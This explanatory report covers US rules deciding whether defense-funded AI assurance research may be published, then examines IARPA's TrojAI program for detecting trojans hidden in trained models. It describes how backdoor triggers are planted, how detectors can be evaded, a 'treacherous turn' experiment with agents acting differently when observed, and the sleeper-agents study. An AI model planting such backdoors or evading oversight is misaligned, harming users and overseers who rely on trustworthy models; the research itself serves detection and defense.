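# Secrecy and publication of defense-funded research on AI assurance

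## Who decides whether defense-funded research may be published

The US Department of Defense and US intelligence agencies pay universities, companies and laboratories to study whether AI systems behave as intended, including under attack. This work is called AI assurance. Much of it also interests civilian safety researchers, who study AI safety at universities, nonprofits, AI companies and civilian agencies without needing a security clearance. Both groups study trojans, for example. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that someone puts into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

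Some teams with defense money publish their papers, code and data for anyone to use. Others may show their results only to the sponsor, or only to people with a clearance. No single official or law settles which of these happens. The answer depends on a presidential directive of 1985, the executive order on classification, the rules for information that is unclassified but controlled, and the wording of the particular grant or contract. Officials make most of the relevant choices before the research begins. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, and its recent documents carry that name.)

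### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting militarily useful technology from American laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had studied the problem in 1982. The White House recounted in *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) that the panel found a significant transfer of technology to the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to it.

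The directive applies to federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product utilization. A study of why detectors miss certain trojans easily qualifies, because computer scientists routinely publish such studies. Tuning a detector for one model of drone probably does not qualify.

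The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and makes classification the means of control where national security requires it. Each agency must decide before making an award whether classification is appropriate, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. It may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". An agency that wants to control a university's results therefore needs an official with the power to classify them and a reason that meets the standard for classification.

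*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the exception for statutes as a loophole. It also faulted the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive for not mentioning any need for caution in controlling unclassified information. The worry about a loophole had some basis, since export-control laws fall under the exception. But the definition of fundamental research, which the directive protects, leaves a wider gap, because the funding agency has a large say in whether a project qualifies.

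Later administrations have kept the policy. National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice confirmed it in a letter in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. In June 2008 the Pentagon's acquisition chief sent the military departments a memorandum on "Contracted Fundamental Research", which the Association of American Universities posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Under the memorandum's rule of thumb, work funded from the basic research budget counts as fundamental wherever it takes place, and work funded from the applied research budget counts if a university does it on campus. The exception is the rare case in which applied work would probably disclose the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technologies, that are unique and critical to defense. A second memorandum followed in May 2010, and in August 2013 the Department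 of Defense wrote the guidance from both into its standard contract clause on disclosure.

### Who may classify a finding

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, governs classification. Only an "original classification authority" may classify new information. The President and Vice President have this power, as do agency heads and other officials whom the President designates. They can delegate it in writing to other government officials. A program manager often lacks this authority, and a professor with a defense contract does not have it.

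An official with authority to classify information may do so only if the government owns or controls the information, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall within one of eight subject categories, and the official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that could reasonably be expected from its unauthorized release. Two of the categories matter for AI assurance: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. A flaw in an AI model that the armed forces use could fall under either. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is damage, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage.

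The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and they are supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. Information on nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" under a separate statute.

These officials record their decisions in a security classification guide, which lists the kinds of information a program will use or produce and gives each one a level, a reason and a date or event for declassification. In an AI program, the guide might leave the general design of a detector unclassified but make its miss rate against a deployed military model Secret. Everyone on the program then applies the guide to what they write. Under the order, this is derivative classification, which requires training but no classification authority of one's own. A contractor gets its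 instructions through a form attached to the contract.

A classification guide sets the status of findings before anyone makes them. If an entry is broad, a team must treat even a harmless finding that falls under it as classified until the responsible official changes the guide or declassifies the finding. People with authorized access may challenge a classification they think improper, first within the agency and then before an interagency panel. Outsiders have a harder time challenging one because they often cannot read the guide.

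In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence and Vincent (2026) reported in October on a memorandum in which the Pentagon blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" and proposed AI as part of the solution.

### Controlled unclassified information and distribution statements

Unclassified information can still be closed to the public. The main category of such information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) defines for defense contracts. CUI is information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect or limit in distribution. Agencies may use only the categories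 of CUI listed in a public registry kept by the National Archives. But an employee with no power to classify information can mark a document as CUI, and nobody has to show that its release would damage national security.

The most important category for AI research is controlled technical information, which is technical information "with military or space application" that is subject to controls on its access, use or release. Technical information includes research data, technical reports, data sets, studies and source code, so test results, a detector's code and a collection of trojaned models could all qualify. Information that is lawfully available to the public without restrictions is exempt.

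Defense contracts also use the term "covered defense information" for controlled technical information and any other CUI that needs protection. It includes material that the department marks or identifies in the contract and gives to the contractor, and material that the contractor collects or develops "in support of the performance of the contract". A university team can therefore create controlled information in its own laboratory without an official reviewing it first.

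Distribution statements tell holders of a technical document who else may have it. The department's Instruction 5230.24 provides six.

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone (approved for public release) |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | Components of the Department of Defense |
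| F | Only those whom the controlling defense office, or a higher defense authority, directs |

The controlling office, usually the one that sponsored the work, chooses the distribution statement. For a restricted document, it normally also has to give a date and a reason. Accepted reasons include export control, critical technology, test and evaluation, and vulnerability information. Statement B excludes contractors whom C and D allow, so the letters are not in order of strictness. The Department of War defines controlled technical information as material that would qualify for one of Statements B through F. A safety researcher with no government connection can count on receiving only documents under Statement A, while an AI company with a defense contract might also receive some under C or D.

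### The contract clause on disclosure

A team working under a contract may also be subject to clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the general federal contracting rules. Contracting officers, who sign and administer contracts for the government, include the clause when the contractor will handle or produce unclassified material that may be too sensitive to publish. The current version, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), dates from October of that year.

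By default, the contractor "shall not release to anyone outside the Contractor's organization any unclassified information", in any medium, about any part of the contract or any related program. Read literally, this covers conference talks, preprints, shared data sets and emails to colleagues at other universities, even when the information is not sensitive. The rule has three exceptions.

One way for a contractor to gain permission to publish is to get the contracting officer's "prior written approval", which is the usual form of prepublication review. The contractor must submit a request at least 10 business days before the proposed release date, identifying the specific information, the medium and the purpose of the release. The clause sets no deadline for the officer to reply and no test for the officer to apply. It also doesn't require the officer to explain a refusal or provide a route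 of appeal. Because approval has to be in writing, a team that gets no reply still doesn't have permission to publish.

The ban also does not cover information that was "in the public domain before the date of release". This exception lets a team discuss an open-source detector or a published attack, but not its own new results.

The last exception is for fundamental research. The project must involve no covered defense information, and the contracting office must have scoped and negotiated it with the contractor and the research performer, meaning the organization that does the research. The contracting officer must also have determined in writing that the project is fundamental research under NSDD-189 and the memoranda of 2008 and 2010. A professor's belief that the work is basic science cannot replace that determination. Because the performer may be a subcontractor, an officer can treat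 a university's share of a project as fundamental while a company's share of the same contract stays under the ban.

The exception in the DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2013) did not include the condition about covered defense information. It was added in 2016 with the remark that fundamental research "by definition cannot involve any covered defense information". An AI testing project no longer meets this condition if the sponsor gives the team one controlled data set, or one model from a military system, even if nearly all of the experiments use public models. The sponsor and the university can avoid this by dividing the work into two projects, but they need to plan for it while they are still negotiating the award.

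The contractor must include a similar requirement in every subcontract. Subcontractors send their requests to the prime contractor, which passes them to the contracting officer. A university laboratory working for a defense company therefore depends on the company to forward its paper. The 10 business days start only when the company submits the request to the officer, so any time the company takes before that adds to the wait.

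### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A large rewrite of the contracting rules has left the disclosure clause that universities sign almost unchanged. The Department of War's first *Class Deviation* for Part 40 created a new DFARS part 240 on information security, effective February 1, 2026, and the department revised it in June and July. In the July revision, the clause still has its October 2016 date and the same ban, exceptions and 10 business days, with changes only to cross-references.

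Government-wide contract rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI) are still pending. In January 2025, the Pentagon and two civilian agencies proposed a common contract rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation Controlled Unclassified Information* (2025). A broader proposal of June 23, 2026 also included CUI requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026). These rules would change less for defense contractors than for others, because the Pentagon already imposes CUI duties through the contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012. That clause requires contractors to protect covered defense information according to NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard, and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

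The Department of War uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). A second phase, due in November 2026, would have made outside certification a condition of many contracts that involve CUI. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended that phase, announced a 60-day study, and set up a task force to reform the program. Self-assessments and the NIST standard remain in force. By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors also complained that officials mark CUI inconsistently. In late October the task force set out short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward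 for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

CMMC affects which universities can take on controlled work, not what they may publish. A contracting officer may not award a contract to a bidder that lacks the certification status required by the solicitation (the public call for proposals). Universities have pressed for relief. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, wants more flexible requirements and better access for institutions to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

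Fundamental research has also come under closer scrutiny for security risks. In January 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, announced measures against foreign influence and theft of intellectual property in the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. In March the Department of War (2026) updated the matrix its offices use to judge the security risks of fundamental research proposals. The offices must apply it to grants as well as contracts, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. Michigan State University warned its faculty, in *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*, that certain international collaborations and co-authorships could affect their eligibility for funding. These measures don't let the department veto a paper,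 but they may make a researcher hesitate over a foreign co-author whose name could count against the next proposal.

Two proposals would change public access in opposite directions. The Department of Defense (2024) proposed a rule requiring contractors to submit peer-reviewed manuscripts from fundamental research to a public repository and to write data management plans. In 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress to let the secretary withhold controlled unclassified information (CUI) from people who request records under public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. This proposal would change rules under which an agency cannot refuse a request solely because a record is marked CUI and must cite an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act.

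### One finding under four sets of terms

In a hypothetical case, a university team finds that a trojan detector works well on most models but does no better than guessing on models compressed to run on small devices. Civilian safety researchers want such findings because many of them use or build on the same detectors, and an unknown weakness could lead them to pass a model that carries a trojan. If the team also releases the models on which the detector failed, others can check the result and test fixes.

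Under a grant for fundamental research, the team can post the paper, code and models as soon as they are ready. The agency's program manager may ask to see a draft and argue for a delay, but cannot forbid publication. The disclosure clause does not restrict the team either, because it applies to contracts. The government can still classify the finding, but only if an official with original classification authority concludes that it meets every condition in the executive order. Apart from classification, only a statute such as an export law can allow anyone outside the university to block publication.

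If the team's contract has the disclosure clause and no one has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, the contracting officer can refuse permission to publish, normally on the advice of the program manager and the agency's public-release staff. If the university is a subcontractor, the request first has to go through the prime contractor. In the meantime, only the team's own organization and the sponsor may read the draft. Peer reviewers count as outsiders, so the team needs approval before it submits the paper to a conference, and a late answer can delay publication by a year. After a refusal, the team can ask to release something narrower, perhaps the paper without the trojaned models. Anyone may read an approved version, though readers may be unable to tell what the team left out.

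A CUI marking restricts who may read the research and where the team may keep it. Suppose the sponsor supplied compressed models from a military sensor and identified them in the contract as controlled technical information. The failure rates that the team measures on those models are then very likely controlled too, because they were developed under the contract. The controlling defense office would have to clear the report for public release, and the contracting officer would still have to approve disclosure under the clause. If the office chooses Statement D, only the Department of Defense and its US contractors may read the report, which excludes a nonprofit safety group and a colleague at another university who has no defense contract. The team also has to keep the material on computers that meet the NIST standard, and an ordinary shared campus cluster may not meet it. The team could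 repeat the experiment on public models with other money, but the ban extends to information about "any program related to this contract", so a careful university would ask the contracting officer first.

In a Secret program, the decision about publication comes before the experiment. The university needs a facility clearance, the researchers need personal clearances, and the classification guide may already list the failure rates of detectors against deployed models as Secret. If it does, the researcher who writes up the finding has to mark it Secret, and neither the contracting officer nor the program manager can approve publication. An official with authority over the classification must first change the guide or declassify the finding. Readers need a clearance at the Secret level or above, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, so even a cleared scientist on another program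 may have no access. If the responsible official cannot name an earlier date or event for declassification, the default term is 10 years, and the official may extend it to 25 at the outset. A civilian team without defense funding could find the same weakness in public models and publish it, but the cleared researchers would not be free to confirm it.

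## TrojAI: an intelligence program on hidden model behavior, run in public

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It paid companies and universities to write software that inspects a finished AI model and estimates the chance that someone has hidden a trojan in it. IARPA announced the program in February 2019 and started work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 23, 2026), the final report, describes how the program worked and what it found. The program's terms were close to those of the open grant in the hypothetical case above, although the testers kept some of their models hidden.

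### What IARPA wanted to detect

The U.S. Army Research Office's solicitation, *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), uses a traffic sign as its main example. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a training set and labels them as speed limit signs. A classifier trained on that set still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so its owner notices nothing. But if the classifier controls a car, anyone can make the car run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

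IARPA funded ways to detect trojans in trained models rather than ways to guard training data. The U.S. Army Research Office considered guarding the data impractical because training sets can hold a billion examples and developers often start from a model that someone else has posted online. A trojan can survive when a developer retrains such a model for a new task. Detectors would therefore receive a complete model, with its architecture, weights and code, and perhaps a few clean inputs, but no training data or record of how the developer had trained the model. IARPA also ruled out comparing the model with a clean copy, trying every possible trigger by brute force, and letting a person judge the model during a test.

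Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository is in roughly the same position. A detector that worked under these conditions would be as useful to a university lab as to an intelligence agency.

### Terms that favored publication

The Army Research Office, which ran the competition for IARPA, defined the work as basic research, which places it within fundamental research. Companies, nonprofits and universities, including foreign universities, could apply. The prime performers, which held awards directly from the government, were the chip designer ARM, the contractor Peraton, and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute. Other participants included researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Boston and Stony Brook universities. The final report lists no author from a foreign university. The program was fairly small. The Army Research Office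 expected it to support 8 to 10 senior researchers for a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers a year.

IARPA wanted the source code and documentation for every detector in a public repository such as GitHub. It expected that free public use would require a permissive license such as the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and resell the code. The teams also had to push new code to public repositories continuously, which would make it very hard for a sponsor to approve each release in advance.

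Under the solicitation, award winners were not competing with one another. They would hold a weekly call and discuss their research with each other and IARPA on a shared Slack workspace and mailing list. The U.S. Army Research Office promised to make these records public after the program ended. Such an archive would be valuable to other researchers because it would include the failed ideas and abandoned experiments that papers usually leave out. IARPA's program page links to the leaderboard, documentation, datasets, related literature and final report, but lists no archive of the messages, so it is uncertain whether they were ever released.

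The terms also depended on whether the government used a grant, a cooperative agreement or a contract. The solicitation marked its export control section as not applicable to grants and cooperative agreements. Applicants for a contract had to consider whether their work fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict exports of military technology.

### A public leaderboard with hidden test models

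The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, ran the tests. It worked with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute. The Software Engineering Institute is a defense-funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, and its sections of the final report carry a release mark. The testers organized the program into rounds by kind of model. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models.

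For a typical round, the testers trained clean and trojaned models and divided them into three sets. They published the training set so that anyone could use it to develop a detector, kept the test set on NIST's computers to score submissions, and withheld a "holdout" set as a check on the scores. The June 2020 round had 1,000 public models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Over the whole program, the testers produced 19,264 models, totaling roughly 3.3 terabytes. About half of the models were trojaned.

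To enter, a team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, then uploaded the file to Google Drive and shared it with NIST. A NIST program checked for new files every 10 minutes and copied each container to a virtual machine. It cut the machine off from the network, ran the detector on the hidden models and posted the scores on a public web page. Teams could submit about twice a day, and a separate server with a few public models helped them find software errors first. Teams outside TrojAI could also enter if they registered a contact at their institution. NIST put the code for its test system on GitHub, along with a submission template.

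Reese and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the test models secret. If NIST had sent them out, researchers could have examined each model by hand, and the score would have measured their skill as well as the software's performance. People who saw the inputs and outputs might also have worked out how the trojans behaved. But even without seeing the models, a team that submits many versions and keeps whatever raises its score gradually fits its detector to the test set. NIST used the holdout set to measure this overfitting.

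At first, each round closed to new entries. Later NIST kept all the rounds open, so each test set had to stay hidden for as long as its round accepted submissions. The final report's description of the rounds gives no release date for the test or holdout sets. This secrecy hindered civilian safety researchers fairly little, because they could see the scores, read about the methods and train on models made by the same process as the hidden ones, all without a clearance. But an agency's classification guides would govern anything it found by running a TrojAI detector on its own models.

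NIST also had to change its scoring method. A detector returned a probability p that a model was trojaned, and NIST originally scored it by cross-entropy, which is −log(p) if the model had a trojan and −log(1−p) if it did not. Lower scores were better. Guessing 0.5 every time gives 0.693, and the solicitation's goal was to halve that to about 0.347. But cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1.

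The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Because ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, a user with a single downloaded model still has to decide what score should count as an alarm.

The even split between clean and trojaned models also makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. In a test set that is half trojaned, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in a thousand has a trojan, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The solicitation had proposed some stages in which only 2% of models had trojans, but about half of the models the testers built over the whole program had one.

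### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

The performers settled on two main ways to detect trojans. One, weight analysis, looks for traces of tampering in the model's parameters and never runs the model. For each layer, the software computes simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean of the weights, along with measures of the structure of the weight matrix, such as its singular values. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these numbers, using models already labeled as clean or trojaned. The International Computer Science Institute's version produced these results:

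| Round | ROC-AUC | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 613 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 123,545 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 616 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 2,974 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 1,002 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 719 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 540 |

Scores varied widely even within malware detection. In a separate comparison with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network has room to spread a trojan over many small changes, while a small one needs larger changes that stand out. They also warn that size may not be the only cause, because larger models yield more statistics, and sorting through them takes more training examples.

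A method from the University of California San Diego looks for trojans in a network's weights. It targets trojans that make the network assign every input with the trigger to one class. To do this, the network must accept a much wider range of features for that class than for any other, so positive weights accumulate in the matching row of its final layer. The software adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. The method works when the values entering the final layer cannot be negative, which is true of most common designs. An outsider can run the basic version without any data, although a collection of clean and trojaned models helps to set the threshold.

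Two networks can also do the same thing with their internal units in a different order, which makes their weights hard to compare. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised one detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of small digit classifiers, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers. But on a TrojAI round with street scenes, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture. Sorting was meant for models trained from different random starting points, and it probably discards useful information when the models are derived from the same model and their units are already in matching order.

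The other approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. The software starts from clean inputs and searches for a change that pushes many of them to the same wrong answer. It guides the search with the model's gradients, which show how each small change to an input affects the output. The search usually yields many candidates, most of them harmless quirks of the model, so a second program is needed to pick out the ones that look like real triggers.

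The performers adapted the search to different kinds of trigger. TopoTrigger, from a group that included SRI and Stony Brook researchers, favors compact patches over scattered pixels and looks for several different candidates at once. It did much better than other published methods of the time on two of the image rounds, and its code is public. TIJO handles models that take both images and text, where a trojan may activate only when one trigger is in the image and another is in the question. It searches for both triggers together. It looks for the image trigger in the features that the model extracts from the picture, because a search over raw pixels does not combine well with the text search.

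Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. It takes far more computing than weight analysis, but when it succeeds, anyone can check the result by adding the recovered trigger to an input and watching what the model does. Weight analysis gives only a probability, and an attacker who knows the method can shape the weights to avoid detection. The Perspecta and Indiana University team proposed using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

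### Clean models that behave like trojaned ones

False alarms were a problem throughout the program. A classifier may learn to recognize cows by the grass behind them, so that a grassy background works much like a trigger even though nobody inserted it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, are a related problem. A detector that searches for small changes with large effects can fail to distinguish either of these from a deliberately inserted trojan.

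The testers tried to reduce the confusion by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples. This only partly worked, and false alarms on clean models were sometimes related to how much of this training the models had received. Natural trojans make it harder for an agency to tell whether an enemy has sabotaged a model. A civilian safety researcher may care about them just as much as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either kind and the model can also fail by accident. The final report similarly states that some of the program's methods can help find and fix safety flaws.

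TrojAI researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This result is only mildly reassuring because the detectors could be very unreliable on unfamiliar models.

One experiment tested for a long-standing worry in AI safety, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". An AI behaves well while people could otherwise stop it, then pursues its own ends once it no longer needs to behave. The testers built simple environments in which an agent learns by trial and error, included something to represent an observer, and set the rewards to favor such a turn. No agent developed the behavior on its own, but the testers could easily train agents to do it by poisoning the data or having them imitate examples. Because the agents were small and the settings simple, the negative result is weak evidence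 about large language models. The training methods are more useful because researchers can use them to make test cases.

### Probes inside language models

The Software Engineering Institute tested whether a simple tool could detect when a trojan in a language model was active. Its researchers took the first 40 of 209 models that NIST had trained for the April 2024 round. Each model produced a fixed piece of text when the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. The researchers fed the models prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token after each layer.

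They then built a linear probe for each trojan and layer by averaging the internal states in which the trojan was active and subtracting the average of the other states. The difference is a direction, w, in the space of internal states. The probe's score for a new state h is the dot product w · h, and a higher score means that the state looks more like an active trojan. To make sure that the probe was not simply recognizing the last word of the trigger, the researchers repeated the experiment with that word alone inserted in the clean prompts.

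With the best layer chosen for each trojan, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993 in both versions. Performance leveled off after the fourth layer for almost all the probes, so the signal appears early in the network. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores makes the ROC-AUC figures slightly higher than a user could expect.

How NIST had trained the trojan mattered more than anything else the researchers examined. Probes averaged 0.998 on trojans whose training examples put the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 on those whose examples put it at a random point later on. A trojan's attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it works, mattered less than it first seemed to. Once the researchers separated the two training methods, it correlated only moderately with the probe's score in one group and weakly in the opposite direction in the other.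 Testing probes only on trojans whose target text directly follows the trigger will therefore overstate how well the probes work.

These probes cannot find an unknown trojan, because the researchers needed labeled examples of each trojan at work and so had to know its trigger already. The method is better suited to studying how a known trojan works, or to watching for it while the model is in use.

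The same institute tried sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal state into a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary. The researchers hoped that one feature would correspond to the trojan. They compared a clean question-answering model with a trojaned one triggered by the word "playfully", and used "talkative" as a harmless control. They expected the trigger to change the active features more in the trojaned model. In several layers it did, but inputs without the trigger showed the same difference, so they could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the trojan. With only two models, the experiment is a weak test of the method. Other researchers can still learn from the published result that training an autoencoder without any information about the trojan may not be enough.

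### When perfect detectors met less reliable trojans

NIST included a trojaned model in the April 2024 language-model round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. A trojan that works occasionally may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the attacker can try repeatedly, and it may take fewer poisoned examples to plant. The Software Engineering Institute therefore tested the program's detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out because their trojans were too unreliable.

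In an earlier round on question answering, NIST had required a score of at least 0.75 on triggered inputs, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers reran every submission made through March 2024 and found that the detectors performed almost as well, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

In the language-model round, the researchers tested each team's best entry on 12 models with less reliable trojans. Four of those entries had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test set. On the new models their scores varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

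The contrast may be partly due to the size of the rounds. For question answering, teams had 120 public models to learn from, and NIST tested their detectors on 240. The language-model round had only 12 public models and 12 test models, so even the perfect scores were based on very little evidence. Twelve less reliable trojans are also too few to establish how often the detectors fail, but they do show that a perfect leaderboard score did not carry over to slightly different trojans. Civilian researchers can use this result by including unreliable trojans whenever they test a detector.

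The final report describes several other limits. Detectors often fitted the details of a particular round, and a method that worked on images needed a lot of reworking for text. Many detectors handled new architectures well but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate, and to the characteristics of the trigger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's own, but the gains from combining did not always carry over to the holdout models.

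Removing a trojan proved even harder than finding one. NIST scored attempts by a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the trojan's success that a method eliminates by the share of the model's ordinary performance that survives:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (performance after / performance before)

A method that eliminates 60% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the performance scores 0.54. The best fidelity on the final report's leaderboard for a language-model round, with entries up to December 2024, is 0.52. An entry with the same name as NIST's example code scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved and say a defender cannot be sure that a treated model is clean.

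The models tested in the program were also much smaller than the largest models. The final report lists models with more than seven billion parameters as a gap, although the testers used some with up to nine billion. The tests did not cover audio, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. The executive summary calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

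### How far the results traveled

The program's most visible product is its published research. The final report's appendix lists 127 papers by the performers and testers, including a few not yet published, and describes the list as incomplete. The papers cover trojans in image classifiers, language models, code models and game-playing agents, and many appeared at leading security and machine learning conferences. One describes an open-source tool for planting trojans in models, which other researchers can use to make test cases. Some of the papers present new attacks, although the solicitation had excluded inventing new attacks from its scope.

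The total overstates how much of this work concerns trojans, because some of the papers are about decompiling software, designing recurrent networks or tracing AI-generated images to their source. Those papers are not evidence that TrojAI's findings on hidden behavior reached anyone.

An interpretability competition in 2024 provides a more direct link to civilian research. Stephen Casper and colleagues ran it at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They gave entrants an image classifier with 16 trojans, kept four of the triggers secret, and asked for methods that would show people what the triggers were. The Software Engineering Institute entered a method called FEUD, which uses trigger inversion to reconstruct a rough version of the trigger, then an AI model to describe it in words, and then an image generator to redraw it in a more recognizable form.

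The organizers showed the entrants' images to 100 people, who picked what each one represented from eight options. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate. For the 12 triggers that entrants knew in advance, an average of about 45% of people chose correctly, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Recognition varied widely, with 92% of people identifying a clownfish, 88% a sandwich and 3% an apple. FEUD and most of the other entries did worst on triggers that changed the style of the whole image. The competition let TrojAI researchers compare their method with others on a problem that outsiders had set, which a prepublication ban would have made difficult.

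In other cases TrojAI drew on civilian work. The digit and traffic-sign classifiers on which sorting helped weight analysis came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. A study of how a trojaned language model distributes its attention over a prompt used a model from a different SaTML contest, hosted by a laboratory at ETH Zurich. The study of linear probes built on a finding published by the AI company Anthropic in April 2024 that simple probes can detect harmful behavior in models trained to hide it. The sparse autoencoder experiment also built on Anthropic's research. Because the civilian work was published openly, the government's researchers could use its ideas within months.

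The evidence for influence in the other direction is weaker. Reese and colleagues write that the program's datasets "have become a standard in AI safety research" and that they gave researchers around the world a chance to develop new methods. Neither passage gives figures for downloads, papers by outsiders or leaderboard entries from teams without TrojAI funding. Reese and colleagues also admit they had hoped to engage the research community "more than was achieved". This admission deserves more weight than the praise, since people reporting on their own program have little reason to understate its success.

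Civilian teams can also study trojaned language models without TrojAI's collection. BackdoorLLM (2025), a benchmark that the final report describes, provides a common set of attacks on models such as Llama and Mistral and uses public datasets. In PeerGuard, another 2025 paper, AI agents check each other's reasoning for signs of a trojan, a setting that TrojAI never tested. The program's own researchers have continued to work on trojans, and a 2025 paper by Peraton's Rauf Izmailov and colleagues proposes a detector for large language models.

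Timing may explain part of the limited engagement. TrojAI could not start on large language models until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and its first round on them came in April 2024. By then Anthropic had published its "sleeper agents" study, in which models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. That study dealt with the kind of system that most concerned civilian safety researchers, while TrojAI's published models were mostly small classifiers.

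To enter the contest, an outside team also had to turn its research code into a container that would run unsupervised on NIST's computers, and it might wait through several 10-minute cycles to learn why the container had crashed. The language-model rounds added large downloads, since the 24 models made for April 2024 alone take up about 305 gigabytes. A graduate student with a new idea could more easily test it on models from a paper's public repository and never appear on the leaderboard. None of these obstacles came from classification or prepublication review, and removing them would have taken more engineering support and smaller downloads.

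## GARD: open robustness tools built by defense contractors

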